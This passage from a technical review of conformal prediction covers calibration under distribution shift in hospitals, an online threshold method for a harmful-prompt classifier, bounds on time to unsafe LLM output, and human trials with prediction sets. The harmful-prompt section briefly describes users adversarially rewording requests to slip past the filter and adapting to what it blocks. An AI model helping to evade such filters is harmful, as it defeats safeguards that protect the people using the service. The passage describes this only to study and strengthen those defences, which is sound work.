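Small calibration samples can also make sets larger on average. In a simulation by Min, Peng and Zou with numerical outcomes, the average interval length fell from 5.19 with 30 calibration cases to 4.63 with 500, while coverage stayed at about 90%. This is probably because each further point of coverage requires more additional length than the last, so an unluckily high threshold adds more length than an equally unlucky low one removes. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (2026) also reports smaller and more stable sets with larger calibration samples.

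Min, Peng and Zou reduce the variation by combining labelled data from a related source with unlabelled local cases. In the simulation with 30 cases, this lowered the standard deviation of the average length from 1.12 to 0.88. However, at their settings the method guarantees at least 88% coverage instead of 90%.

### Recalibrating on local data

A hospital can restore marginal coverage by computing a new threshold from its own labelled cases, as Mehrtens and colleagues did for tumour slides from new clinics. The new threshold doesn't make the model better at telling patients apart, so the sets may have to be much larger.

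*Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* shows how much this can differ between sites. The study tested networks on retinal scans from other sources, first with the original thresholds and then after recalibrating each class on 10% of the new scans. These are the results for one of the networks:

| New source | Thresholds | Coverage | Average size | Singletons |
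|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2 | Original | 92.1% | 1.02 | 95.0% |
| D2 | Local | 95.0% | 1.08 | 91.4% |
| D3 | Original | 75.4% | 1.04 | 94.8% |
| D3 | Local | 95.4% | 1.91 | 20.7% |

With the original thresholds, the sets were almost the same size at both sources. The network was of little use on D3, but this became clear only with the local thresholds, with which it could give a single label for just one scan in five.

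The kidney models would probably have done no better. Suppose logistic regression still put "kidney disease" in every Boston set and couldn't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. To reach 90% coverage, it would have to add "no kidney disease" to 87% of the sets, which would bring the average set size to 1.87 labels out of two.

The local cases need true labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) analyses what happens if a developer uses the model's own first choices instead. With the score it studies, a set can contain only the model's first choice. By the usual rank argument, the probability that it does is about 1 − α, whatever the new data look like. In tests with an 80% target and 41 degrees of change in the data, the average size was 0.80. Because no other label can enter the set, coverage can't exceed the model's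 accuracy, so it can fall to any level while the average size stays the same.

When only the mix of classes has changed and the hospital knows the new mix, it can reweight the old calibration cases without labelling new ones, as Mehrtens and colleagues suggest. Other methods reweight cases to match the new patients' measurements, but they don't help if the same measurements now indicate a different diagnosis. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, coverage at a 95% target was 84.7% both with and without such weights. The average set size was between 0.88 and 1.00 labels across all methods and targets, and did not reveal the shortfall.

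Pooling labelled cases from several hospitals gives a larger calibration sample, but the coverage guarantee then applies only to the pool as a whole. Extra coverage at one hospital can hide a shortfall at another. You, Ou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, using 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 hospitals. They predicted deaths with three models and calibrated patients separately according to whether a particular measurement was on record. On pooled test data, this brought the worst-covered group closer to the target for all three models. When they evaluated each hospital separately, the improvement was smaller for two models, and for the third the worst-covered group moved further from the target.

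Calibrating each hospital separately avoids this but brings back the problem of small samples. Papamichalis and colleagues had 120 to 200 cases at each of four hospitals. When they rounded the thresholds up far enough for the hospitals' sets to agree in 84% to 96% of cases, coverage was 97% to 99%, but the sets averaged 1.7 to 1.9 of the two possible labels.

A local threshold also becomes outdated when the patients or equipment change, unless the method updates it during use. Eniolade suggests treating a drop in coverage as an alarm, but a hospital can measure coverage only once it knows the true diagnoses. Until then, it can compare the sizes and labels of its prediction sets with those from the calibration period. XGBoost's share of empty sets rose from 3% in India to 53% in Boston. Logistic regression's average set size hardly changed, but counting the labels would probably have shown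 that every set included "kidney disease".

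## Harmful-prompt detection: set size when the prompts change

A company that runs a language model can check each incoming prompt with a small classifier. The prompts change over time, partly because some users reword harmful requests to get past the check, so a fixed threshold can lose its coverage, as the hospitals' thresholds did. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to adjust the threshold during use when only about one prompt in twenty has a true label.

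The study used WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts labelled with 14 classes, one for harmless prompts and 13 for kinds of risk in areas such as privacy and misinformation. It trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify prompts using 10,719 ordinary examples. On separate test prompts, the model's top prediction was correct for 79% of ordinary prompts but only 59% of adversarially reworded ones.

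### Correcting the threshold after each prediction

Most online conformal methods learn after every prediction whether the set contained the true label. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) gives the basic rule, in which η is a step size:

- After a miss, raise the threshold by η(1 − α).
- After a hit, lower the threshold by ηα.

With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a miss raises the threshold by 0.009 and a hit lowers it by 0.001, so one miss balances nine hits. After T predictions, the total change is η × (number of misses − αT), which means that

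miss rate − α = (final threshold − starting threshold) / (ηT).

The threshold can't drift far, because a very high one produces full sets, which never miss, and a very low one produces empty sets, which always miss. The right-hand side therefore approaches zero as T grows. This holds for any order of prompts, so the argument doesn't need exchangeability. However, it only shows that average coverage meets the target in the long run, which a fixed cycle of nine full sets and one empty set would also achieve.

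A prompt filter rarely gets this much feedback, because nobody checks most of the prompts it allows or blocks.

### A prediction set or a label, but not both

In Skalse and colleagues' setting, for each prompt the system either outputs a prediction set and never learns whether it contains the true label, or outputs no set and asks a person or a stronger model for the label.

The set contains every label whose probability is within m of the highest one. With m = 0 it normally contains only the most probable label, and with m = 1 it contains all 14. If the highest probability is 0.60 and the next two are 0.25 and 0.10, then m = 0.4 gives a set of two. If the highest probability is only 0.40, the same m gives all 14 labels, because even a label with zero probability is within 0.4 of the highest. An unsure classifier therefore produces large sets under this rule, whereas some of the kidney models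 produced empty ones.

Skalse and colleagues define coverage and inefficiency as follows:

coverage = (prompts with a set that contains the true label) / (all prompts)

inefficiency = (total number of labels in the sets) / (prompts with a set).

When the system requests a label (a query), the prompt counts as a miss but doesn't affect the average set size. If the system queries 5.4% of prompts, coverage cannot exceed 94.6%, even if every set includes all the labels. To reach 90% coverage, 95.1% of its sets must contain the true label. Counting queries as misses discourages unnecessary ones, and any lower limit on coverage also holds for the share of sets that contain the true label.

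### How β controls the trade-off

The method, OCPQ, gives each candidate value of m a reward:

- 1 − m(1 − β) if the set contains the true label
- 0 if it does not

A query also gets a reward of 0. The user chooses β between 0 and 1. A full set has m = 1, so its reward is always β, while a correct set with m = 0 gets a reward of 1. This invented example shows the average reward for three values of m.

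| m | Coverage | Reward, β = 0.3 | Reward, β = 0.5 | Reward, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.4 | 75% | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.675 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

As β rises, the best choice changes from a single label to a moderate-sized set and then to the full set. Always returning one label gives an average score equal to the classifier's accuracy, so the full set scores higher once β exceeds that accuracy. With β = 0.7, a single label is better than the full set on the ordinary prompts, where accuracy is 79%, but worse on the adversarial ones, where accuracy is 59%. In tests on images, Skalse and colleagues found that coverage rose steeply within a narrow range of β, and they warn that choosing β may be delicate.

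OCPQ has to learn the best m although it sees few labels. It keeps a running total for each candidate and processes each prompt like this:

1. With probability ε, query the label. Work out what each m would have earned and add 1 − (1 − reward)/ε to its total.
2. Otherwise, choose m at random, favouring candidates with high totals, and output the set. Add 1 to every total.

On average, a total grows by (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (1 − (1 − reward)/ε), which simplifies to the reward. The totals are therefore correct on average, even though the system has no performance data for most of its sets.

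The coverage guarantee follows from the reward for full sets. Always returning the full set would earn β per prompt, so the best fixed m earns at least that. Suppose OCPQ earns r less per prompt than the best fixed m. It then earns at least β − r. Since misses and queries earn nothing and no set earns more than 1, its coverage is also at least β − r. With T prompts, |M| candidate thresholds and a query rate of ε = T^(−1/3), Skalse and colleagues prove that

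expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln |M|) + 1) / T^(1/3).

With the experiment's 6,404 adversarial prompts and six candidates, the subtracted term is 0.20, so even β = 1 guarantees only 80% coverage. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 400,000 prompts.

No such guarantee is possible for set size without further assumptions. If the classifier always gave the true label its lowest score, a prediction set would have to include every label to contain the true one.

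### Results on ordinary and adversarial prompts

Skalse and colleagues ran OCPQ on the two kinds of prompt separately, in ten random orders each.

| | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 8,584 | 6,404 |
| Expected query rate | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Expected number of queries | 419 | 345 |
| Highest possible coverage at that rate | 95.1% | 94.6% |

They plot coverage and average size for values of β from 0 to 1. Coverage stayed above the theoretical limit for both kinds of prompt, and adversarial prompts needed larger sets to reach the same coverage. They give exact figures for adversarial prompts at β = 0.75, where they varied the number of candidate thresholds:

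| Candidate thresholds | Guaranteed coverage | Measured coverage | Average size | Share of sets containing the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 77.6% | 5.75 | 82.0% |
| 64 | 48% | 72.1% | 2.99 | 76.2% |

The last column leaves out the queries. The version with 8 thresholds has higher coverage but much larger sets, probably because one of the eight thresholds always gives the full set and OCPQ starts by choosing among them at random. Replacing a random 24% of the other version's sets with full sets would also bring coverage to 82.0%, with an average size of about 5.7.

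OCPQ with 64 thresholds produces much smaller sets than a filter that reaches the same coverage by returning full sets at random. If a filter returned only the most probable label, which is right 59% of the time, it would have to replace some of these single labels with full sets to reach 76.2% coverage. Its average set size would then be about 6.4, compared with 2.99 for OCPQ. The classifier's lower-ranked labels evidently contain useful information about the adversarial prompts.

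The measured coverage is far above the guarantee, so the sets may be larger than the user needs. Skalse and colleagues offer a version that estimates its coverage from the queried prompts and adjusts β to match the target. If the target is 80% and estimated coverage so far is 86%, it sets β to 0.74 for the next period, which is as long as all earlier periods combined. Coverage of 74% in that period would bring the average to 80%.

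The experiment doesn't show how quickly OCPQ adapts when the prompts change, because each run used only one kind of prompt in random order. A simpler method should also work in such a run. A filter could query the first 345 adversarial prompts, calibrate once by the ordinary method, and keep that threshold. Coverage on the remaining prompts would typically be within about 2 percentage points of a 90% target. OCPQ's advantage is that its guarantee holds for any fixed sequence, including one that switches from ordinary to adversarial prompts halfway through.

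But the sequence must not depend on the system's earlier answers. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters for a filter because users can see what it blocks and change their next prompt accordingly.

### Comparing whole curves

Skalse and colleagues also compared OCPQ with adaptive conformal inference (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), which they initially calibrated on 2,141 ordinary prompts. Much like the basic rule above, this method adjusts its threshold after every prediction, so it needs a label for every prompt.

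Comparing OCPQ at β = 0.8 with adaptive conformal inference at an 80% coverage target would be misleading. The target is the coverage that adaptive conformal inference is designed to reach, while β is OCPQ's reward for a full set and gives only a loose lower bound on coverage. Suppose OCPQ covered 88% with an average of five labels and adaptive conformal inference covered 80% with three. Adaptive conformal inference would have smaller sets, but it might need an average of six labels to reach 88%.

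A fair comparison varies each method's setting and plots average set size against coverage. The points for each method form a curve, so the reader can compare sizes at equal coverage. If one method's curve is lower everywhere, that method is better at every coverage level. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the coverage required.

Skalse and colleagues varied the target coverage of adaptive conformal inference from 65% to 95% and β from 0 to 1. Adaptive conformal inference produced smaller sets at comparable coverage, as expected, since it sees every label. They call the gap surprisingly small given how little information OCPQ receives, especially on adversarial prompts. On the ordinary prompts, OCPQ used about 419 labels and adaptive conformal inference used 8,584. Queries also lower OCPQ's coverage in this comparison, while adaptive conformal inference receives its labels without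 any reduction in coverage.

### Allow, block or review

A filter has to turn each prediction set into an action. If the set contains only "harmless", the filter can allow the prompt. If the set contains only kinds of risk, the filter can block the prompt. If the set contains both, the filter can send the prompt to a person or a stronger model for review. Here are some possible sets for a prompt whose true label is "privacy".

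| Prediction set | Size | Contains the true label | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| privacy | 1 | yes | block |
| misinformation | 1 | no | block |
| privacy, misinformation, harmful language | 3 | yes | block |
| harmless, privacy | 2 | yes | review |
| harmless, misinformation | 2 | no | review |
| harmless | 1 | no | allow |

Only the last of the six sets lets a harmful prompt through, but three count as misses. The largest set needs no review because all its labels lead to the same action, as with the grouped skin diagnoses.

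Larger sets usually mean more reviews, but average size doesn't determine how many. With 14 labels, an average of 2.99 could mean that every set is mixed, or that none are because every set with more than one label contains only risks. If every set contained either one label or all 14, 15% would need review at an average size of 2.99 and 37% at 5.75. For the adversarial prompts, that would mean about 930 or 2,210 reviews, in addition to the 345 queries. A company can compare review counts, unlike average set size, with the number its reviewers can handle.

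OCPQ queries prompts at random, so its queries don't concentrate on suspicious ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that choosing which prompts to query cannot improve the guarantees in their worst-case setting. A company would still want people to review prompts with mixed sets, and those reviews would produce more labels. But the labels would come from unusually difficult prompts, and a method that learned from them without correction would probably enlarge its sets and send even more prompts to review.

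As with the message filter in the first section, overall coverage can be high even when many harmful prompts get the set "harmless". The classifier's scores suggest that this is a real concern. Its accuracy across all test prompts was 69%, but its average F1 score across the 14 classes was only 0.39, so it must have recognised some classes poorly.

### Lower bounds on the time to an unsafe output

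A guarantee can also concern the model's responses instead of the prompt's category. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts how many times a model can answer the same prompt before it produces something unsafe, such as toxic text. Let T be the position of the first unsafe response in the sequence. The method gives a lower bound L for each prompt and aims for T ≥ L on, say, 90% of prompts.

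The first unsafe response can't come before the first response, so L = 1 is always a valid lower bound. Like a full set, it has 100% coverage but gives no information about the prompt. Unlike with set size, a larger L is more informative.

If each response is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(T ≥ L) = (1 − p)^(L − 1).

For p = 0.001, the largest L with at least 90% coverage is 106, which corresponds to at least 105 safe responses before the first unsafe one. For p = 0.01, it is 11, and for p above 0.1, it is 1. A bound of 1 is trivial and can result from a poor method or a risky prompt, just as a full prediction set can result from a weak classifier or an ambiguous input.

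Calibration is difficult because unsafe responses are often rare. If a model gives ten safe responses to a prompt, the developer knows only that T is above 10. Davidov and colleagues therefore decide before sampling how many responses to generate for each calibration prompt. Their method either skips the prompt or generates enough responses to check the bounds under consideration, up to a limit. A prompt that had a one-in-four chance of being selected counts four times in the estimated miss rate, to represent similar prompts that the method skipped. The method sets the selection chances to keep the estimate as stable as the budget allows.

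The test used Llama 3.2 1B and 99,442 sentence beginnings from a dataset for measuring toxicity. The model generated about 30 million completions, and another classifier judged which were toxic. At a 90% target, the uncalibrated bounds covered too many prompts and were unnecessarily low. A simple allocation of the budget gave unstable bounds that missed the target when the budget was small. The optimised method stayed close to 90% at every budget, and its average bound rose as the budget grew, an improvement that would not have been visible from the coverage figure alone.

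The average bound is even easier to manipulate than average set size. A method could return L = 1,000,001 for a random 10% of prompts and L = 1 for the rest. Its coverage would be at least 90% and its average bound 100,001, without using any information about the prompts. Reporting the median bound and the share of bounds equal to 1 would reveal this.

Davidov and colleagues caution that the guarantee is marginal, so a company can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds hold. The guarantee can also fail when users change how they write.

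### Controlling errors among accepted answers

Some systems return one answer or none. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies selective classification, described in the section on skin lesions, to question answering. The model answers only if its uncertainty is below a calibrated threshold. The table shows results on multiple-choice questions with a 5% target, over 100 random splits of the data.

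| Model | Error rate without abstention | Calibrations that found no threshold | Questions answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 0 | 66.1% | 4.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 0 | 39.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.9% | 34 | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 86 | 4.1% | 5.5% |

The last two columns average only the calibrations that found a threshold. Three of the models have similar error rates among their answers, but one of them answers almost four times as many questions as another. The share of questions answered therefore has the same role as set size. If calibration finds no threshold, the system satisfies the guarantee by answering nothing, so it is not useful.

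Vicuna-13B exceeded the 5% target on average in its 14 successful calibrations. The guarantee allows this because it limits the chance of accepting a bad threshold over all calibrations, including those that find no acceptable threshold. A model that rarely calibrates successfully may do so mainly when its calibration sample happens to be easy. The experiments also tried many thresholds without the correction that the main theorem requires.

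When a model answers in free text, a prediction set may fall short of the target coverage even if it includes every answer the model generated. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, build prediction sets from several answers that a model generates to the same question. Suppose that for 30 of 200 calibration questions, none of the generated answers is acceptable. The lowest achievable miss rate is then about 15%, and no way of choosing among the answers can guarantee 90% coverage. A classifier with 14 labels doesn't have this limit, because it can always return all 14.

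Systems that combine prediction sets with abstention raise a further problem because researchers count abstentions differently. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*, let a model return a single answer, return a set or abstain. They count an abstention toward coverage when it avoids a wrong guess, and they leave single answers out of the average set size. Skalse and colleagues give abstentions no such credit and include single answers in the average.

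Suppose a system handles 1,000 questions. It gives a single label for 600 of them, and 560 of those labels are right. It gives a set of three labels for another 300, and 280 of those sets contain the right label. It abstains on the remaining 100, and its best guess would have been wrong on 60 of those.

| Way of counting | Coverage | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | 840/1,000 = 84% | 1,500/900 = 1.67 |
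| Tayebati and colleagues | 900/1,000 = 90% | 900/300 = 3.00 |
| Answered questions only | 840/900 = 93.3% | 1,500/900 = 1.67 |

The system would miss a 90% coverage target under the first way of counting but meet it under the other two. If the system abstained on every question, its coverage would be zero under the first. Under the second, its coverage would equal the model's error rate, so a worse model would have higher coverage.

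## People who are given the sets: trials of accuracy and reliance

A prompt filter can act on its prediction sets automatically, but a doctor or an image labeller who is given a set still has to choose one answer. Several trials have tested whether smaller sets lead to better choices.

### Three labels or a conformal set

Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered trial with the three tasks from the first section: naming objects, recognising emotions and classifying names. They recruited 450 people online, 50 for each combination of task and type of help. Some participants got no help, some saw the model's three most probable labels, and some saw a conformal set. To match coverage between the top-three lists and the conformal sets, the researchers measured how often the top three labels included the true one in the calibration data, and used that rate as the conformal sets' target coverage.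 The conformal sets averaged fewer than three labels in every task.

Participants knew the stated coverage, but not the model's probabilities or its ranking of the labels. After 20 practice questions, they answered 50 more, or 100 in the object task, where each photograph appeared for 0.22 seconds. They saw the right answer after every question and earned a bonus for accuracy.

The table gives effect sizes, with p-values in brackets. Each effect size is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation among participants.

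| Comparison | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: three labels vs no help | 0.3 (0.1) | 0.8 (<0.001) | 0.6 (0.003) |
| Accuracy: conformal vs no help | 0.8 (<0.001) | 1.0 (<0.001) | 1.0 (<0.001) |
| Accuracy: conformal vs three labels | 0.5 (0.01) | 0.4 (0.02) | 0.7 (<0.001) |
| Time: three labels vs no help | 0.1 (0.6) | 0.3 (0.1) | 0.2 (0.3) |
| Time: conformal vs no help | 0.4 (0.07) | 0.2 (0.3) | 0.9 (<0.001) |
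| Time: conformal vs three labels | 0.2 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.5) | 0.9 (<0.001) |

Conformal sets led to more accurate answers than three-label lists in all three tasks. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. Higher coverage can't explain this gain, because the conformal sets had slightly lower coverage on the test comments (91.8% against 94.4%). Conformal sets made people clearly faster only in the task of classifying names.

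The trial doesn't show why the conformal sets helped. They were smaller on average, but their varying size also gave participants a sign of the model's uncertainty. A follow-up with 50 more people used the same emotion model and coverage target but a less well-tuned score, which raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points to 56.9%, though with standard errors of 1.2 and 1.3 points, the drop could be due to chance. At any given set size, people did about equally well with both versions, but the less well-tuned score produced fewer singletons, the sets on which people were most accurate.

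Participants were less accurate on cases with larger conformal sets, even when they never saw the sets, so people and models tend to find the same cases hard. The sets helped most when they contained only one label. This may explain why a more accurate object model improved people's answers more with conformal sets than with three-label lists. A more accurate model produces more single-label sets, but it does not shorten the lists.

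People with conformal sets still did worse than the model alone on two of the tasks. In the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than participants who saw its sets. About 92% of the sets contained the true label, so participants must have chosen a different label in more than a third of the sets that contained it.

Participants took 95%, 92% and 99% of their answers from the conformal sets in the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying set sizes may help people see when to trust a set. But people could match the coverage rate without rejecting the right sets. With 92% coverage, for example, someone could choose an answer outside the set in 8% of cases, all of them cases where the set contained the true label.

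### Familiar and corrupted images

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, gave 599 people the harder task of labelling ImageNet photographs from a list of 1,000 labels. Participants saw no predictions, the model's top prediction, its top ten predictions, or a RAPS set with a 95% coverage target. The top-one and top-ten displays included the model's probabilities, while the RAPS display listed labels in order of probability but omitted the numbers.

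Each person labelled 16 images, of which 12 had heavy blur, snow or frost added. The researchers grouped images as easy or hard by how much probability the model gave the true label, and balanced smaller and larger sets within each group. These are their accuracy estimates, with dashes for figures they give only in charts.

| Images | Average set size | Set contains true label | Top ten contain it | No help | First choice | Top ten | Conformal set |
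|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, smaller sets | 8.0 | 90% | 100% | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | 16.6 | 100% | 100% | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 30.1 | 90% | 60% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 90.8 | 90% | 20% | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On hard, familiar images, people given conformal sets were 74.2% accurate when the sets averaged 8 labels, but 52.8% accurate when they averaged 51.5. Both kinds of set contained the true label 90% of the time. The images with larger sets may also have been harder to recognise.

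On easy corrupted images, people gave worse answers with conformal sets than with either of the other displays, although every display contained the true label. On hard corrupted images, they did better with conformal sets than with the top-ten list, but the sets contained the true label far more often, so coverage was not equal. In the last row, people given sets of about 91 labels with 90% coverage were no more accurate than with no help. The top-ten list was worse than no help, probably because people trusted it when it omitted the true label.

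Hullman and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that prediction sets have small benefits, since the sets' advantage over top-ten lists on corrupted images was only 4 percentage points. That figure averages a loss of about 6 points on easy images and a gain of about 15 on hard ones. A developer who could tell easy images from hard ones might do better by choosing the display for each image.

The coverage guarantee does not apply to the corrupted images, since the model was calibrated on clean ones. The sets kept 90% coverage on the hard corrupted images in the trial, but Zhang and colleagues found that coverage tended to be about 80% on other selections of corrupted images. They don't know whether large sets would still help if coverage fell further.

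Most people relied heavily on the sets. On familiar images, 90% of participants with conformal sets took every answer from them, and on corrupted images 48% did. When these participants mislabelled a familiar image, the right label was in the set 60% of the time. Larger sets sometimes guided people towards nearly right answers. On hard corrupted images, answers averaged 3.4 steps from the true label in a hierarchy of concepts when sets were larger, and 4.2 when they were smaller.

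### Equal coverage and unequal help

Prediction sets can help people classify cases from some groups more accurately than cases from others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether giving each group the same coverage would even out the benefit. The groups were of people in the data, not of participants. The 600 participants identified occupations from photographs of people in four age categories, occupations from biographies of men and women, or emotions from recordings of male and female actors.

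Some participants saw sets calibrated with a shared threshold, and others saw sets with a separate threshold for each group, all with a 90% coverage target. The researchers used odds ratios to compare each group's results with those of people who had no help. If unaided accuracy is 60%, the odds of a right answer are 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.37 raises them to 2.06, or 67% accuracy, while an odds ratio of 0.91 lowers them to 1.37, or 58%.

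| Task | Thresholds | Coverage gap (points) | Size gap (labels) | Odds ratios of the groups | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Shared | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.06 to 1.34 | 1.26 |
| | Separate | 2.6 | 3.16 | 0.91 to 1.37 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Shared | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.46 to 1.63 | 1.12 |
| | Separate | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.44 to 1.91 | 1.33 |
| Recordings | Shared | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.34 to 1.36 | 1.01 |
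| | Separate | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.12 to 1.43 | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, separate thresholds made coverage more equal but the benefit of the sets less equal. The researchers had predicted this, because equalising coverage gives larger sets to the group for which the model is less accurate, and larger sets help people less. With separate thresholds, the sets seemed to lower accuracy for photographs of older people, although the ratio of 0.91 was compatible with no effect.

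The pattern is consistent, but the evidence for each task is weaker than the last column suggests. The highest ratio divided by the lowest is always at least 1, so chance alone would produce an apparent gap, especially with four groups. The researchers also reported no significance test of the difference between shared and separate thresholds.

Set size doesn't explain every gap either. The trial included a third kind of set, built with a single probability cut-off chosen to fix the average size. For biographies, these sets differed in size by only 0.01 labels between men and women. Yet the odds ratio was 1.91 for women and 1.42 for men, as unequal as with separate thresholds.

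Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set sizes or the share of singletons across groups, instead of coverage. This could make people's accuracy more equal in tasks like these, where every wrong answer counts the same. It would be riskier for a doctor who uses the sets to rule out diseases, because the sets would omit the true diagnosis more often for the group with less accurate predictions.

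### A set does not rank its members

These trials measured how often people chose the right label. Hullman and colleagues object that accuracy is a poor general measure of how good a decision is. A doctor may be right to test for melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma does more harm. They also argue that coverage can't determine the best decision, because a prediction set doesn't show which of its labels are more probable.

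A user with accurate probabilities and no other information does best to multiply the value of each outcome of an action by its probability, add the results, and choose the action with the highest total. A set with 95% coverage leaves the user to work out the probabilities. Suppose a doctor initially gives diagnoses A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and then receives the set "B, C". The first three rows below follow from strategies that Hullman and colleagues describe or from ignoring the set. The last row uses invented records.

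| How the doctor uses the set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Gives the set 95% and keeps the initial odds within it | 5% | 63% | 32% |
| Treats its members as equally likely and rules out the rest | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows how past cases with exactly this set turned out | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The last doctor has the best information. Marginal coverage of 95% is an average, so this particular set can still miss 20% of the time, and in the records, C is the most common diagnosis in such cases. The doctor in the second row wrongly applies the average coverage to this set, and so favours B.

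People may also use a set to decide which labels to examine first, or as a clue to similar labels outside it. Some of Zhang's participants formed their own opinion and then checked whether the set contained it, while others started from the set. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

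A prediction set can help a doctor only if the doctor doesn't already know exactly how probable each diagnosis is given the patient's features. But hospitals usually keep doctors in charge because doctors may know something the model doesn't, such as how the patient behaved during the examination. Even accurate model probabilities can then be misleading, because they leave out that information.

Sets may still be the better display in some cases. A person who treats a 90% probability as certainty may consider more alternatives after seeing a set, and accurate probabilities for many classes require a lot of data. But the emotion trial suggests that an unranked set can leave out useful information, and ordering its labels by probability would not change its coverage.

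### Acting on the worst case

One kind of user does have a clear rule. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, published a month before Hullman's paper, studied people who want a guaranteed minimum value in all but a share α of cases. Their rule is to find the worst outcome of each action among the labels in the set, and then choose the action whose worst outcome is best:

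chosen action = the a that maximises min over y in C of u(a, y).

Here C is the prediction set and u(a, y) is the value of action a when the true label is y. Kiyani and colleagues illustrate the rule with chest X-rays, using values they drew up with AI assistance.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
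| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose the set is "normal, pneumonia". Across these two conditions, the lowest value is 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics, 2 for quarantine and 4 for more testing, so the doctor orders more tests. If the set contains the true condition, the value of that choice is at least 4. Averaged over patients, sets contain the true condition with probability at least 1 − α, so the chosen action does at least as well as its worst case in the set with at least that probability.

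Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below 0.5, no rule that uses only the set gives a better guarantee than this one across all data distributions compatible with the set's coverage. They also prove that someone who knew the true probabilities and wanted the best average guarantee could reach it by applying this rule to suitably designed sets, and so would lose nothing by using a set instead of the probabilities.

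Hullman and colleagues accept the result but point out that not everyone wants to maximise the worst case. In the X-ray example, if the patient has a 90% chance of being normal and a 10% chance of pneumonia, taking no action has an average value of 9.0, compared with 4.3 for more testing. If the probabilities are reversed, antibiotics average 9.2 and more testing 6.7. When only these two conditions are possible, more testing never has the highest average value, whatever their probabilities, yet the worst-case rule always chooses it because both alternatives could go badly wrong.

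That caution can be worth the loss in average value. In the X-ray experiment, a policy that maximised average value chose no action for over 60% of patients with COVID-19. Kiyani and colleagues' method, designed for users who want to guard against the worst case, reduced that share to below 10% at α = 0.02 and lowered the average value by less than 5%.

### The smallest set may not be the most useful

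For a user who plans for the worst case, the labels in a set matter more than their number. The set "normal, pneumonia" guarantees a value of 4, the same as the full set of four conditions. The set "pneumonia, COVID-19, lung opacity" is larger than the pair but guarantees 7, because more testing works reasonably well for all three.

Suppose a patient has an 85% chance of pneumonia, a 7% chance of being normal, and a 4% chance each of COVID-19 and lung opacity. This table compares the smallest set that reaches a given coverage for this patient with the set that gives the best guarantee.

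| Coverage for this patient | Smallest set | Guaranteed value | Set with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | pneumonia | 10 | pneumonia | 10 |
| At least 90% | pneumonia, normal | 4 | pneumonia, COVID-19, lung opacity | 7 |
| At least 95% | pneumonia, normal and one other | 4 | all four | 4 |

At 90%, the method that minimises set size includes "normal" because it is the second most probable label. The other set leaves out "normal" and covers 93%. The doctor orders more tests with either set, but the larger one has a stronger guarantee.

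Kiyani and colleagues don't require the same coverage for every patient. For each patient, their method picks the set that maximises

guaranteed value + β × coverage,

and calibration chooses a single β for which the sets reach the overall target. In the example, the method returns only "pneumonia" for β below 37.5, the three abnormal conditions for β between 37.5 and about 42.9, and the full set above that. It therefore spends coverage where it costs the least value. In their experiments, this gave better guarantees and a higher average value than the same worst-case rule with sets built from standard scores.

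### Choosing α for the people who use the sets

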